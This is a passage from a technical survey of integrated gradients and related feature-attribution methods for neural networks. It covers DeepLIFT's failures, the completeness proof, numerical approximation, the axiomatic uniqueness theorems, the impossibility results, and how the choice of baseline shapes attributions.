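| Contribution of $x_1$ | 1.5 | 2 |
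| Contribution of $x_2$ | −0.5 | −1 |

The difference comes from where the constant 1 appears. In $f$ it is inside the outer ReLU, which combines both inputs. Half of the change in that ReLU's input only brings it up to the threshold, so the rule halves the credit of both inputs. In $g$ the constant is in the branch for $x_1$, so it reduces only the credit of $x_1$.

The cause is that the chain rule holds for derivatives but not, in general, for the ratios of finite differences that DeepLIFT multiplies. Multiplying derivatives layer by layer gives the derivative of the whole function, wherever the boundaries between layers fall. Multiplying ratios also works along a single chain of numbers, because the intermediate differences cancel. But where several inputs meet, the ratio describes their joint change and the rule applies it equally to each of them, so the result depends on which inputs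 the network combines first.

DeepLIFT's newer RevealCancel rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, but it is not implementation-invariant in general either. At (3, 1, 1), it assigns $x_1$ an attribution of 2 in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3))$ but 1.875 in $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3))$, although the two networks compute the same function.

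The 2017 paper reports the same two results for layer-wise relevance propagation as for Rescale. Those results come from a version of the rule that leaves the bias out of the denominator. With the bias included, the rule equals gradient times input and gives (3, −1) for both networks. These attributions are the same for both networks, as implementation invariance requires, but they do not add up to the output of 1.

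The deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation violate sensitivity on $f$ because they discard negative signals. If $x_1$ stays at 3 while $x_2$ goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 2 to 1, but both methods give $x_2$ an attribution of zero.

### The formula and the completeness proof

Let $F$ be the output to explain, $x$ the input and $x'$ the baseline. The integrated gradient of feature $i$ is

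$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. For a photograph and a black baseline, the points in between are darker copies of the photograph. The integral is the average gradient with respect to feature $i$ along this line, and the factor in front is the total change in feature $i$. Economists had already used the same formula, the Aumann-Shapley method, to share the cost of a project among its participants.

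As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the gradient of the saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is 1 until $x = 1$ and 0 after that. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

The line from (0, 0) to (3, 1) consists of the points $(3\alpha, \alpha)$. Along it, both $f$ and $g$ output zero until $\alpha = 0.5$ and $x_1 - 1 - x_2$ after that, with gradient 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. The average gradients are 0.5 and −0.5, and multiplying them by the distances 3 and 1 gives the attributions (1.5, −0.5). The calculation doesn't depend on the layers, so the two networks get the same attributions.

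The attributions also add up to the change in the output, which is the completeness property. The proof treats the output along the line as a function of one variable, $G(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$. By the chain rule, its slope is

$$G'(\alpha) = \sum_i \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this slope from 0 to 1 gives $G(1) - G(0)$, the total change in the output. On the right-hand side, the integral of each term is the integrated gradient of one feature, so

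$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

A ReLU has no derivative at its kink, but a line that crosses kinks at isolated points has the same integral.

Sensitivity follows from completeness. If the baseline and the input differ in only one feature, every other feature receives zero attribution, so the one that differs receives the entire change in the output. Integrated gradients therefore meets both requirements, but this does not establish whether it is the only method that does.

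Sundararajan and colleagues illustrated completeness with a language model that assigned a probability of 0.5307 to "than" as the next word after "the shareholders claimed more". The four input words received attributions of −0.1814, −0.1363, 0.1890 and 0.6609, which add up to 0.5322. The word "more" had the largest attribution, and its plain gradient was −0.0009.

### From an integral to a sum

Deep networks are too complicated to integrate by formula, so in practice a program averages the gradient at $m$ points along the line:

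$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each point requires a forward and a backward pass. With $m = 1$ and a zero baseline, the sum reduces to gradient times input, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. For the saturated function, where the correct value is 1, the sum gives 0.8 with 5 points, 0.96 with 25 and 0.992 with 125.

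Completeness provides a check on the numerical approximation of the integral, because the attributions should add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of that difference, and recommends adding steps if the gap is larger.

However, this check can miss errors. For the network $f$ at (3, 1), five points give attributions of 1.8 and −0.6 instead of 1.5 and −0.5. The errors of 0.3 and −0.1 partly cancel, so the total is 1.2 instead of 1, a gap of 0.2. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the sum of the features' numerical errors, so it can be small even when individual attributions are well off.

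Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the error in numerical approximations of integrated gradients. A network of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling is piecewise linear, so the line from the baseline to the input breaks into segments on which the gradient is constant. Multiplying each segment's gradient by its length and adding the results gives the exact integral. On three CIFAR10 networks, they compared this with the usual approximate sum, using enough points for the attributions to add up to roughly the right total. The approximate attributions still had an average relative error of 25–45%.

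The exact method does not work for networks with attention or certain normalisation layers. It is also slow: Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, estimate that it needs about 14,000 gradient computations per image for large models. Most users therefore still need to approximate the integral with a sum, and there are better ways to compute one.

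The simplest improvement is the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step instead of using only one. With five steps on the saturated function, the right-hand ends give 0.8, the left-hand ends give 1.2, and the trapezoidal rule gives exactly 1. The exact result is a coincidence, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the rule needed 20–40% fewer samples on average.

Another approach is to space the points unevenly. Swain and Singhi noticed that, for an image that brightens from black, the gradients change fastest at about a tenth of full brightness, when the content becomes recognisable to the network. Their method, RiemannOpt, estimates from 200 images how fast the gradients change at each stage of the line, and places more points where they change quickly. The same points then serve for every other image. The researchers measured the gap between the total attribution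 and the change in the output, as a share of that change, on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Points on the line | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 70.8% | 37.4% | 16.6% | 6.6% |
| Placed by RiemannOpt | 40.4% | 22.3% | 12.3% | 6.5% |

RiemannOpt helps most with few points, and its advantage almost disappears by 128 points. The average gap was still above 5% at 128, so a user who picks a number from the lower part of the 20–300 range without checking may be far from the true integral.

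Changing the network can also make the integral easier to compute. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) does this by removing the bias from every layer. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the logit, and the gradient is the same everywhere on the line from zero to the input. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline then equals gradient times input, so a single backward pass gives the exact result. This speedup matters most when attributions are part of training and must be recomputed at every step. Hesse and colleagues found that removing the biases reduced accuracy surprisingly little, but it has to be done when the model is trained, so it does not help explain an existing model.

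*Explaining Explanations* (2020) instead replaces each ReLU with a smooth curve and proves, for a one-layer network, that fewer points are needed as the curve becomes smoother. The attributions then describe the smoothed network, which differs slightly from the original.

Language models tend to need more steps than the 2017 range suggests. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps. The totals settled by around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, while a Qwen model was more erratic and the researchers used 1,000. *XU-RS* (2026) adjusted the number of points to the difficulty of each case. Of its 128 baselines, 123 got 512 points and five got 2,048, for a total of 73,216 gradients. Using 2,048 points for every baseline would have required 262,144. Nobody ran that full calculation, so any loss of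 accuracy is unknown.

### Five networks from 2017

The 2017 paper applied the method to five networks, none of which its authors had trained. For object recognition, it used GoogLeNet with a black image as the baseline, which works poorly for dark objects. The accompanying post also discusses two photographs that the network had mislabelled "walking stick" and "vacuum cleaner". In both, the attributions fell on blurry shapes that resemble those objects.

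Another network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. In the example shown, the edges of the lesions had positive attributions and the interiors had negative ones, which suggests that the network relied on the edges. The attributions were meant to let doctors compare the network's evidence with their own judgement.

A text network classified questions by the type of answer they called for, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. The attributions recovered rules that people had already written by hand ("how many" calls for a number) and suggested new ones ("total number" does too). They also showed that the network treated the name "Charles" as evidence for a yes/no question, an accident of the training data. According to the code repository maintained by Dhamdhere, Mudrakarta and colleagues, a 2018 follow-up used integrated gradients to evaluate the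 robustness of question-answering networks.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" applies integrated gradients to a translation system, attributing each German output word to the English input words. "Und" was attributed mostly to "and", and "Morgen" mostly to "morning". This network was so nonlinear that the sum that approximates the integral needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

The chemistry application used networks from Steven Kearnes and colleagues that predicted whether a molecule would be active against a given biological target, a step in the search for new drugs. The input described each atom and each pair of atoms, and the baseline set all these features to zero. In one molecule, pairs of atoms joined by a bond accounted for 46% of the prediction and all other pairs for −3%. A few chemists looked at attributions for 100 active molecules and immediately recognised the important chemical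 groups, such as aromatic rings.

In a variant of the network with a single convolution layer, several carbon atoms in one molecule had exactly the same attribution, 0.0043, although they had different neighbours. For instance, the carbon at position 3 was bonded to an oxygen atom and the one at position 2 was not. The researchers examined the architecture and found that one convolution layer did not fully combine the features of atoms and atom pairs. As a result, any two atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each kind contributed identically, whatever they were bonded to.

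The network still predicted well, so its accuracy had not revealed the flaw. The researchers suggested that an atom's type and bonds already reveal much about its neighbours, in which case a simpler model that only counts atoms might do as well. This is the strongest evidence for the method among the 2017 applications, because the researchers could confirm the flaw from the network's design. The retinal, question and translation examples show only that the attributions look sensible to people.

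## What the axioms prove and what they leave open

Integrated gradients satisfies sensitivity and implementation invariance, but so does any method that adds up gradients along a curve from the baseline to the input, as long as no feature ever moves away from its final value. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan and colleagues therefore added more axioms, which they claimed leave only methods that follow a path. They also claimed that symmetry then singles out the straight line. Later researchers found gaps in both claims and closed them with extra conditions. Even the repaired theorems do not guarantee that attributions help anyone predict what a network will do, and a theorem published in 2024 shows that sometimes attributions cannot help.

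### Path methods

Let $\gamma(\alpha)$ be a path that starts at the baseline when $\alpha = 0$ and reaches the input when $\alpha = 1$. The path method for $\gamma$ gives feature $i$ the attribution

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

This is the gradient for feature $i$, weighted by how fast the feature is changing. On the straight line, every feature changes at a constant rate, $x_i - x'_i$, and the formula becomes integrated gradients. The attributions from any path add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, and they depend only on the function, not on the network's layers.

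Attributions can depend on the path. For $F = x_1 x_2$, the output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). If the path changes $x_1$ first, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ changes, so $x_2$ gets all the credit, and reversing the order gives it all to $x_1$. On the straight line, both partial derivatives at the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ equal $\alpha$, which averages ½ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, so each feature gets ½.

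*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) represents the credits for this function as areas, for any path. If the path is a curve in the unit square, with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis, the credit of $x_1$ is the area under the curve and the credit of $x_2$ is the area above it. The curve $(t, t^2)$ lies below the diagonal and gives $x_1$ a third of the credit and $x_2$ two thirds.

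Completeness holds if the function has a gradient at almost every point of the path and its slope is bounded. The 2017 proof lacks the condition on the path. A gradient almost everywhere in the input space is not enough, because the path might run along a kink. For example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has a kink wherever its inputs are equal, so its partial derivatives do not exist at any point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and integrated gradients has no value for that path.

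### Friedman's theorem

The claim that axioms lead to path methods comes from economics. In 2004 Eric Friedman published a theorem about cost sharing, where several participants each demand some amount of a service and must divide the total cost. The theorem uses completeness and two more axioms:

- **Dummy:** if the function does not depend on a feature, that feature gets zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call this Sensitivity(b).
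- **Linearity:** the attributions for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* that, under dummy and linearity alone, the attribution of feature $i$ can depend on the function only through its partial derivative with respect to $i$. Suppose $F$ and $G$ have the same partial derivative for feature $i$ everywhere. Then $F - G$ does not depend on feature $i$, so by dummy the feature gets zero attribution for $F - G$. By linearity, it gets the same attribution for $F$ as for $G$.

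Friedman proved that a cost-sharing method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is a weighted average of one or more path methods whose paths are monotone, meaning that no feature reverses direction. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley introduced the Aumann-Shapley method in 1974. It uses only the straight path and matches integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. All demands grow in proportion from zero to their final size, and each participant pays, for each unit they demand, the average marginal cost of their demand along this path.

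"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) applied Friedman's cost-sharing theorem to neural networks without a new proof, arguing that attribution and cost sharing are mathematically the same problem. Lundstrom and colleagues pointed out that Friedman's cost function is smooth and never falls when a demand grows, and that his cost shares are never negative. But a network's output can fall when a feature grows, a ReLU is not differentiable at zero, and attributions can be negative.

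These differences make the 2017 claim false. Take $x_1 x_2$ again, with a baseline of (0, 0) and the input (1, 0), and a path that makes a detour through (0, 1) and (1, 1):

| Stretch of the path | Feature that moves | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0, 1) | $x_2$, from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) to (1, 1) | $x_1$, from 0 to 1 | +1 |
| (1, 1) to (1, 0) | $x_2$, from 1 back to 0 | −1 |

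The attributions are (1, −1). The method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. However, it gives $x_2$ an attribution of −1 even though $x_2$ has the same value in the baseline and the input. An average of monotone paths could not produce this result, because on such paths no feature gets a negative attribution for a function that never falls as its inputs grow.

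Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls on any monotone path from the baseline to the input, no feature may get a negative attribution. The only methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are averages of monotone path methods. The proof adds a linear function to a smooth network function, steep enough that the sum is non-decreasing, like a cost function. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and by linearity the attributions of the added function can be subtracted. The result extends to networks with ReLUs and max-pooling if the paths do not run along kinks.

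They found the same flaw in two other uniqueness claims from 2020. They left open whether a method can satisfy the original axioms without being an average over paths, including paths with detours.

### Symmetry and the straight line

Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output. A method preserves symmetry if two such features get equal attributions whenever their values are equal in the input and equal in the baseline. For $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), this requirement rules out the curve $(t, t^2)$, which gives the two features unequal attributions.

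The general argument works the same way. If one feature lags behind the other on some stretch of the path, there is a symmetric function that behaves like a product on that stretch. For that function, the path method gives the lagging feature more credit. So the two features must move together along the whole path. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

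Lerma and Lucas noticed that the argument applies only when the two features start at the same value and end at the same value. Otherwise the path need not be straight. They constructed a rule that follows the straight line in the symmetric case and bends in others. From (0, 0) to (1, 2), it follows the curve $(t^2, t^2 + t)$. The function $x_1 x_2$ equals 2 at (1, 2). The straight-line rule attributes 1 to each feature, while their rule attributes 7/6 to $x_1$ and 5/6 to $x_2$. Both rules preserve symmetry, so symmetry alone does not establish uniqueness. Lerma and Lucas describe their rule as artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line for it.

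Methods used in practice can also follow paths other than the straight line. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) introduced a path that adapts to the network to reduce noise, and argued that this path preserves symmetry too.

### Integrated gradients and the Shapley value

Symmetry also does not uniquely determine integrated gradients if a method may average over several paths. The Shapley value averages over every path that changes the features one at a time from baseline to input, along the edges of the box between the two points. It therefore satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy, implementation invariance and symmetry, as integrated gradients does.

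With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree for $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) but not for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3). For the minimum, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the smaller input, giving (1, 0). The Shapley value gives (0.5, 0.5), because the output stays at 0 until both features have been switched on.

Sundararajan and colleagues called preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective." Both methods satisfy the axioms, so the axioms don't determine which result is better. Raising $x_1$ a little raises the output and raising $x_2$ a little does not, which supports (1, 0). The case for (0.5, 0.5) is that setting either input to 0 makes the output 0.

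Integrated gradients can be unstable when two inputs are nearly equal. For min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline, it gives (1, 0) at (1, 1.01) and (0, 1) at (1.01, 1), while the Shapley value is (0.5, 0.5) at both points. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that integrated gradients can be this sensitive in networks with ReLU or max functions, but not when the gradient changes gradually.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an example that seems to favour integrated gradients. For $x_1^{100} x_2$ at (2, 2), with a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley value gives each feature half of the output. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ 100/101 of it, because $x_1$ is 100 of the 101 factors. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the equal split naive, but it also has a justification, since the output is zero without $x_2$, however often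 $x_1$ appears.

Sundararajan and colleagues also gave practical reasons for preferring integrated gradients to the Shapley value. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so changing them one at a time from the baseline to the photograph, in a single order, takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than integrated gradients needs. The Shapley value also requires running the network on inputs that mix pixels of the photograph with pixels of the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues speculated that these mixtures may be so unlike the training data that they distort the attributions.

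### Four repaired proofs of uniqueness

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies each of four sets of conditions:

| Methods considered | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Methods that use a single monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
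| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline, for smooth functions | A fixed rule for products of powers, continuity |

Affine scale invariance requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change, for example when both the input and the model are converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius. This axiom closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. Shifting and rescaling the features turns any baseline into (0, …, 0) and any input that differs from it in every feature into (1, …, 1), so every path must be a stretched copy of one basic path. Symmetry makes the basic path the diagonal, which remains a straight line when stretched.

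Proportionality requires that when a function depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, each feature's share is proportional to its value, just as investors in a common fund split the returns in proportion to what they put in. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3)$ at (1, 3), where the output is 1, integrated gradients gives 0.25 and 0.75. The Shapley value gives 0.5 each, because neither feature passes the threshold alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining networks.

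Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one function responds to feature $j$ at least as strongly as another responds to feature $i$, everywhere in the box between the baseline and the input, then $j$ gets at least as much attribution per unit of change as $i$. For networks with ReLUs, the proof needs either non-decreasing positivity as well, or a version of symmetric monotonicity that compares small finite changes instead of derivatives.

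The fourth proof starts from products of powers, such as $x_1^{100} x_2$, and requires a method to divide the output in proportion to the exponents. Polynomials can approximate any smooth function the proof covers, so continuity extends the rule to those functions. This comes close to assuming the answer, because integrated gradients divides the output of these products in the same way.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that the proofs make integrated gradients a natural choice among path methods, but one that still depends on assumptions, because each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. They are right about the class but wrong about the path. None of the four proofs assumes the straight line, and only the one based on symmetry assumes that the method uses a path at all. Every proof does take the baseline as given. For $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), moving the baseline from (0, 0)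 to (1, 0) changes the attributions from (½, ½) to (0, 1), and no axiom in the table favours either baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that there is a single best method, since economists have proved that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property.

### The impossibility theorem

A method can satisfy all these axioms and still not help someone understand how the network behaves. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. The proof requires the class of models to be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

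Three functions of one input show how this happens. Each can be written as a small ReLU network, and the baseline is 0 and the input 2:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution of $x$ | Effect of a small increase in $x$ at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| $2x - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

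Completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in every row, because $x$ is the only feature. The attribution therefore doesn't help anyone decide whether a small increase in $x$ would raise the output. Any strategy that uses only the attribution answers "yes" with the same probability $p$ whether the correct answer is yes or no.

By linearity and dummy, the attribution of $x$ is still 1 if each function also has a separate term for a second feature. The construction works because a function can bend anywhere between the baseline and the neighbourhood of the input, so it can reach the same output with any slope near the input.

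An attribution of zero can mislead in the same way. The function $-x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ is 0 at both the baseline $x = 0$ and the input $x = 2$, so $x$ gets an attribution of 0, although the function has slope 1 at the input. Someone checking whether the network relies on a feature it should ignore would wrongly conclude that it doesn't rely on $x$.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to three tasks: describing the model's behaviour near an input, finding spurious features, and algorithmic recourse (telling people what they could change to get a different decision). The theorem still allows some uses of attributions. If the model is known to be linear, dividing a feature's attribution by its difference from the baseline gives its weight, which is enough for all three tasks. A non-zero attribution from a method that satisfies the dummy axiom also proves that the function depends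 on the feature somewhere, though not necessarily near the input.

The theorem covers only methods that are complete and linear in the required sense. The plain gradient is not complete, yet it gives the right answers (0.5, 0 and −1) for the three functions in the table. But it is reliable only for very small changes, since the function may bend again just beyond the input. The theorem also leaves out conditional SHAP, which replaces absent features with values that are likely given the present ones. When features are correlated, it can give credit to a feature that the model does not use.

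The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it does not measure how often trained networks behave like the functions in the table. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model on altered inputs, which they found can outperform more complex attribution methods. For each function in the table, one more run at $x = 2.1$ is enough to answer the question.

The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the attributions. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That is too strong, because integrated gradients satisfies completeness and linearity.

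A separate result shows that some requirements do conflict. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry the same linear information. "Complete" here describes the ranking and is unrelated to attributions adding up. A collinear pair is equally likely to be ranked in either order. Caraker and colleagues checked the work with 305 theorems in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and proposed averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models as a remedy.

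### Whether attributions should add up

The impossibility theorem depends on completeness, and some critics of integrated gradients doubt that completeness is desirable. To make the attributions sum to the difference between the network's outputs at the input and the baseline, the method must count gradients along the whole path, including at the baseline. Someone asking about a photograph may not care how the network responds to small changes in a black baseline image.

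Completeness also forces a method to divide effects that belong to several features jointly. For $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), setting either feature to 0 lowers the output by 1, so the two effects add up to 2, although the output is only 1. Giving each feature ½ makes the attributions sum to the output, but ½ is not the effect of removing either feature. The critics see the same problem in dividing credit for any joint decision, and they would rather give up completeness.

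The main reply is that attributions without a fixed total have no natural scale, so it is unclear whether a score of 0.5 is large. The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Removing one feature takes a single extra run of the network, which is less than integrated gradients needs, but removing each of 10,000 pixels in turn takes 10,000 runs. Integrated gradients needs far fewer because each of its steps covers all the pixels at once.

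Whether attributions should satisfy completeness depends on what they are for. Sundararajan and colleagues defend completeness for cases where the numeric value of the score matters, such as a network that sets insurance premiums from a customer's credit record. If a customer pays 300 dollars more than the baseline customer, attributions that add up to 300 account for the whole difference. If she asks how to lower her premium, the insurer would do better to change her details in the input and rerun the network.

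## Choosing the baseline

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT divide up the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, so whoever picks the baseline also picks the difference to explain. Suppose an insurer charges a yearly premium of 400 dollars, plus 100 dollars for each accident and 2 cents for each mile driven. A customer with two accidents who drives 15,000 miles pays 900 dollars. Her attributions depend on the customer the insurer compares her with:

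| Baseline customer | Baseline premium | Difference to explain | Credit of accidents | Credit of mileage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accidents, no miles | 400 | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| No accidents, 10,000 miles | 600 | 300 | 200 | 100 |

Her mileage matters more than her accidents when the baseline is someone who never drives, but less when the baseline is an accident-free customer who drives 10,000 miles. Both rankings are correct. The first explains why she pays 900 dollars rather than 400, and the second explains why she pays 900 rather than 600. The formula is linear, so the reversal is not due to numerical error. In a nonlinear network, the baseline also determines the line along which integrated gradients averages the gradient.

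### The original advice

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by the way people assign blame. People judge a cause by imagining the situation without it, and the baseline represents that absence. The researchers recommend checking that the network's score at the baseline is close to zero, so that the attributions add up to almost the whole output and can be read as shares of it.

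Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline to contain no signal, as well as to have a low score. An attacker can change a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that the network's score for "elephant" is exactly zero. With that picture as the baseline, the attribution map for a photograph of an elephant could contain traces of the microscope and the tampering. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the two conditions for an object classifier, but Sundararajan and colleagues found that black may show edges more cleanly. For text, they use an all-zero word vector.

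### The blind spot

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT assign zero attribution to any pixel that has the same value in the photograph and the baseline, even if the network's output depends on that pixel, because both methods multiply by the difference between the two values.

A two-pixel image is enough to show the consequences. Let 0 stand for black and 1 for white, and let $F = (1 - x_1)\,x_2$, which is highest when the left pixel is black and the right pixel is white. The image (0, 1) gets the top score of 1. Integrated gradients gives these attributions:

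| Baseline | Pixel values | Output at the baseline | Credit of left pixel | Credit of right pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | (½, ½) | ¼ | ⅜ | ⅜ |
| Most distant image | (1, 0) | 0 | ½ | ½ |

The black and white baselines are both blank and both score zero, so each satisfies the original advice, but they lead to opposite conclusions about which pixel matters.

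In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show that integrated gradients with a black baseline gives no credit to the black parts of a killer whale, and that a baseline of any other single colour gives none to pixels of that colour. In their medical example, a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, but an all-zero baseline gives blood sugar no credit for the high risk of a patient whose blood sugar is 0, a fatal level. They add that this happens because a baseline is meant to represent missing features, which should get no credit, but 0 can also be a real measurement.

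### Five ways to stand for "nothing there"

Sturmfels and colleagues looked for baselines without this fault, using the image classifier Inception V4.

One possible baseline is the image farthest from the input, with each pixel set to black or white, whichever is farther from its actual value. No pixel can then match the baseline. But this image resembles a crude negative of the photograph and still contains a good deal of information about the object, so the attributions no longer explain the prediction relative to an absence of information.

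A blurred copy of the photograph comes closer to what people mean by missing detail, but with this baseline, pixels in areas of even colour receive little attribution because they look like their neighbours and blurring hardly changes them. Edges and fine texture receive more.

A uniform noise baseline gives every pixel a random value. Some values happen to fall close to those of the photograph, which leaves random gaps in the attribution map. Averaging the maps from many noise baselines fills the gaps. A variant adds Gaussian noise to the photograph itself, which leads to a method very close to SmoothGrad.

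The last option is to use other photographs from the training data as baselines, again averaging the attributions over many of them. The network has seen images of this kind, but not the blends of baseline and input along the path between them.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels in each with either an average value or a blurred copy, and recorded how fast the logit fell. Noise and training photographs did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as these when the test also removed pixels by blurring, which suggests that a baseline scores better when the test represents missing pixels in the same way. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) proposes a uniform baseline meant to be uninformative and also uses it in its removal test, so the same doubt applies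 to its results.

In another test, the researchers removed a box around the centre of each map's attributions. All the baselines scored about the same, and only slightly better than a map of random noise, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph.

Judging baselines by how their maps look is also unreliable. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits after setting the brightness of the top left corner to $255 \times y/9$, where $y$ is the digit. The network learned to classify the digits from the corner's brightness. An edge detector, which does not use the network, produced maps that looked right because they traced the digit, while maps made with training images as baselines showed the corner. A black baseline would give the corner no credit for any zero, because the corner is black when $y = 0$. The researchers did not conclude which baseline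 is best.

### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, turned the average over training examples into a method called expected gradients. If $D$ is the distribution of the data, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

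In practice, a program draws a random training example $x'$ and a random point on the line from it to the input $x$, multiplies the gradient at that point by $x - x'$, and repeats this $k$ times. The mean of the $k$ results estimates integrated gradients averaged over baselines from the training data. DeepSHAP similarly averages DeepLIFT scores over the data. The attributions add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the data.

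On the two-pixel function, if half of the training images are black and half are white, expected gradients gives each pixel ½, the average of the first two rows of the table. The blind spot remains, because if the left pixel were black in every training image, it would still get nothing. For a linear model, the formula reduces to the weight times the difference between the feature and its average, so a feature at its average value gets no credit. If the insurer's customers drive 10,000 miles on average, a customer who drives exactly 10,000 gets zero for mileage, although it adds 200 dollars to her premium. Zero is correct for explaining why her premium differs from other people's, but not for explaining what she is paying for.

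Running integrated gradients with 100 steps for each of 100 baselines takes 10,000 gradient computations. Expected gradients can use any number of samples, but halving the sampling error takes four times as many. Sturmfels and colleagues found that, with 500 samples for each method, the total attribution settled later for expected gradients than for integrated gradients with a single baseline.

Erion and colleagues needed the method for training networks with a penalty on unwanted patterns in their attributions, such as large differences between neighbouring pixels. A single draw per image is enough here because the errors average out over many training steps, so the method adds only one gradient calculation to each step. In earlier work they cite, integrated gradients made training up to 30 times slower.

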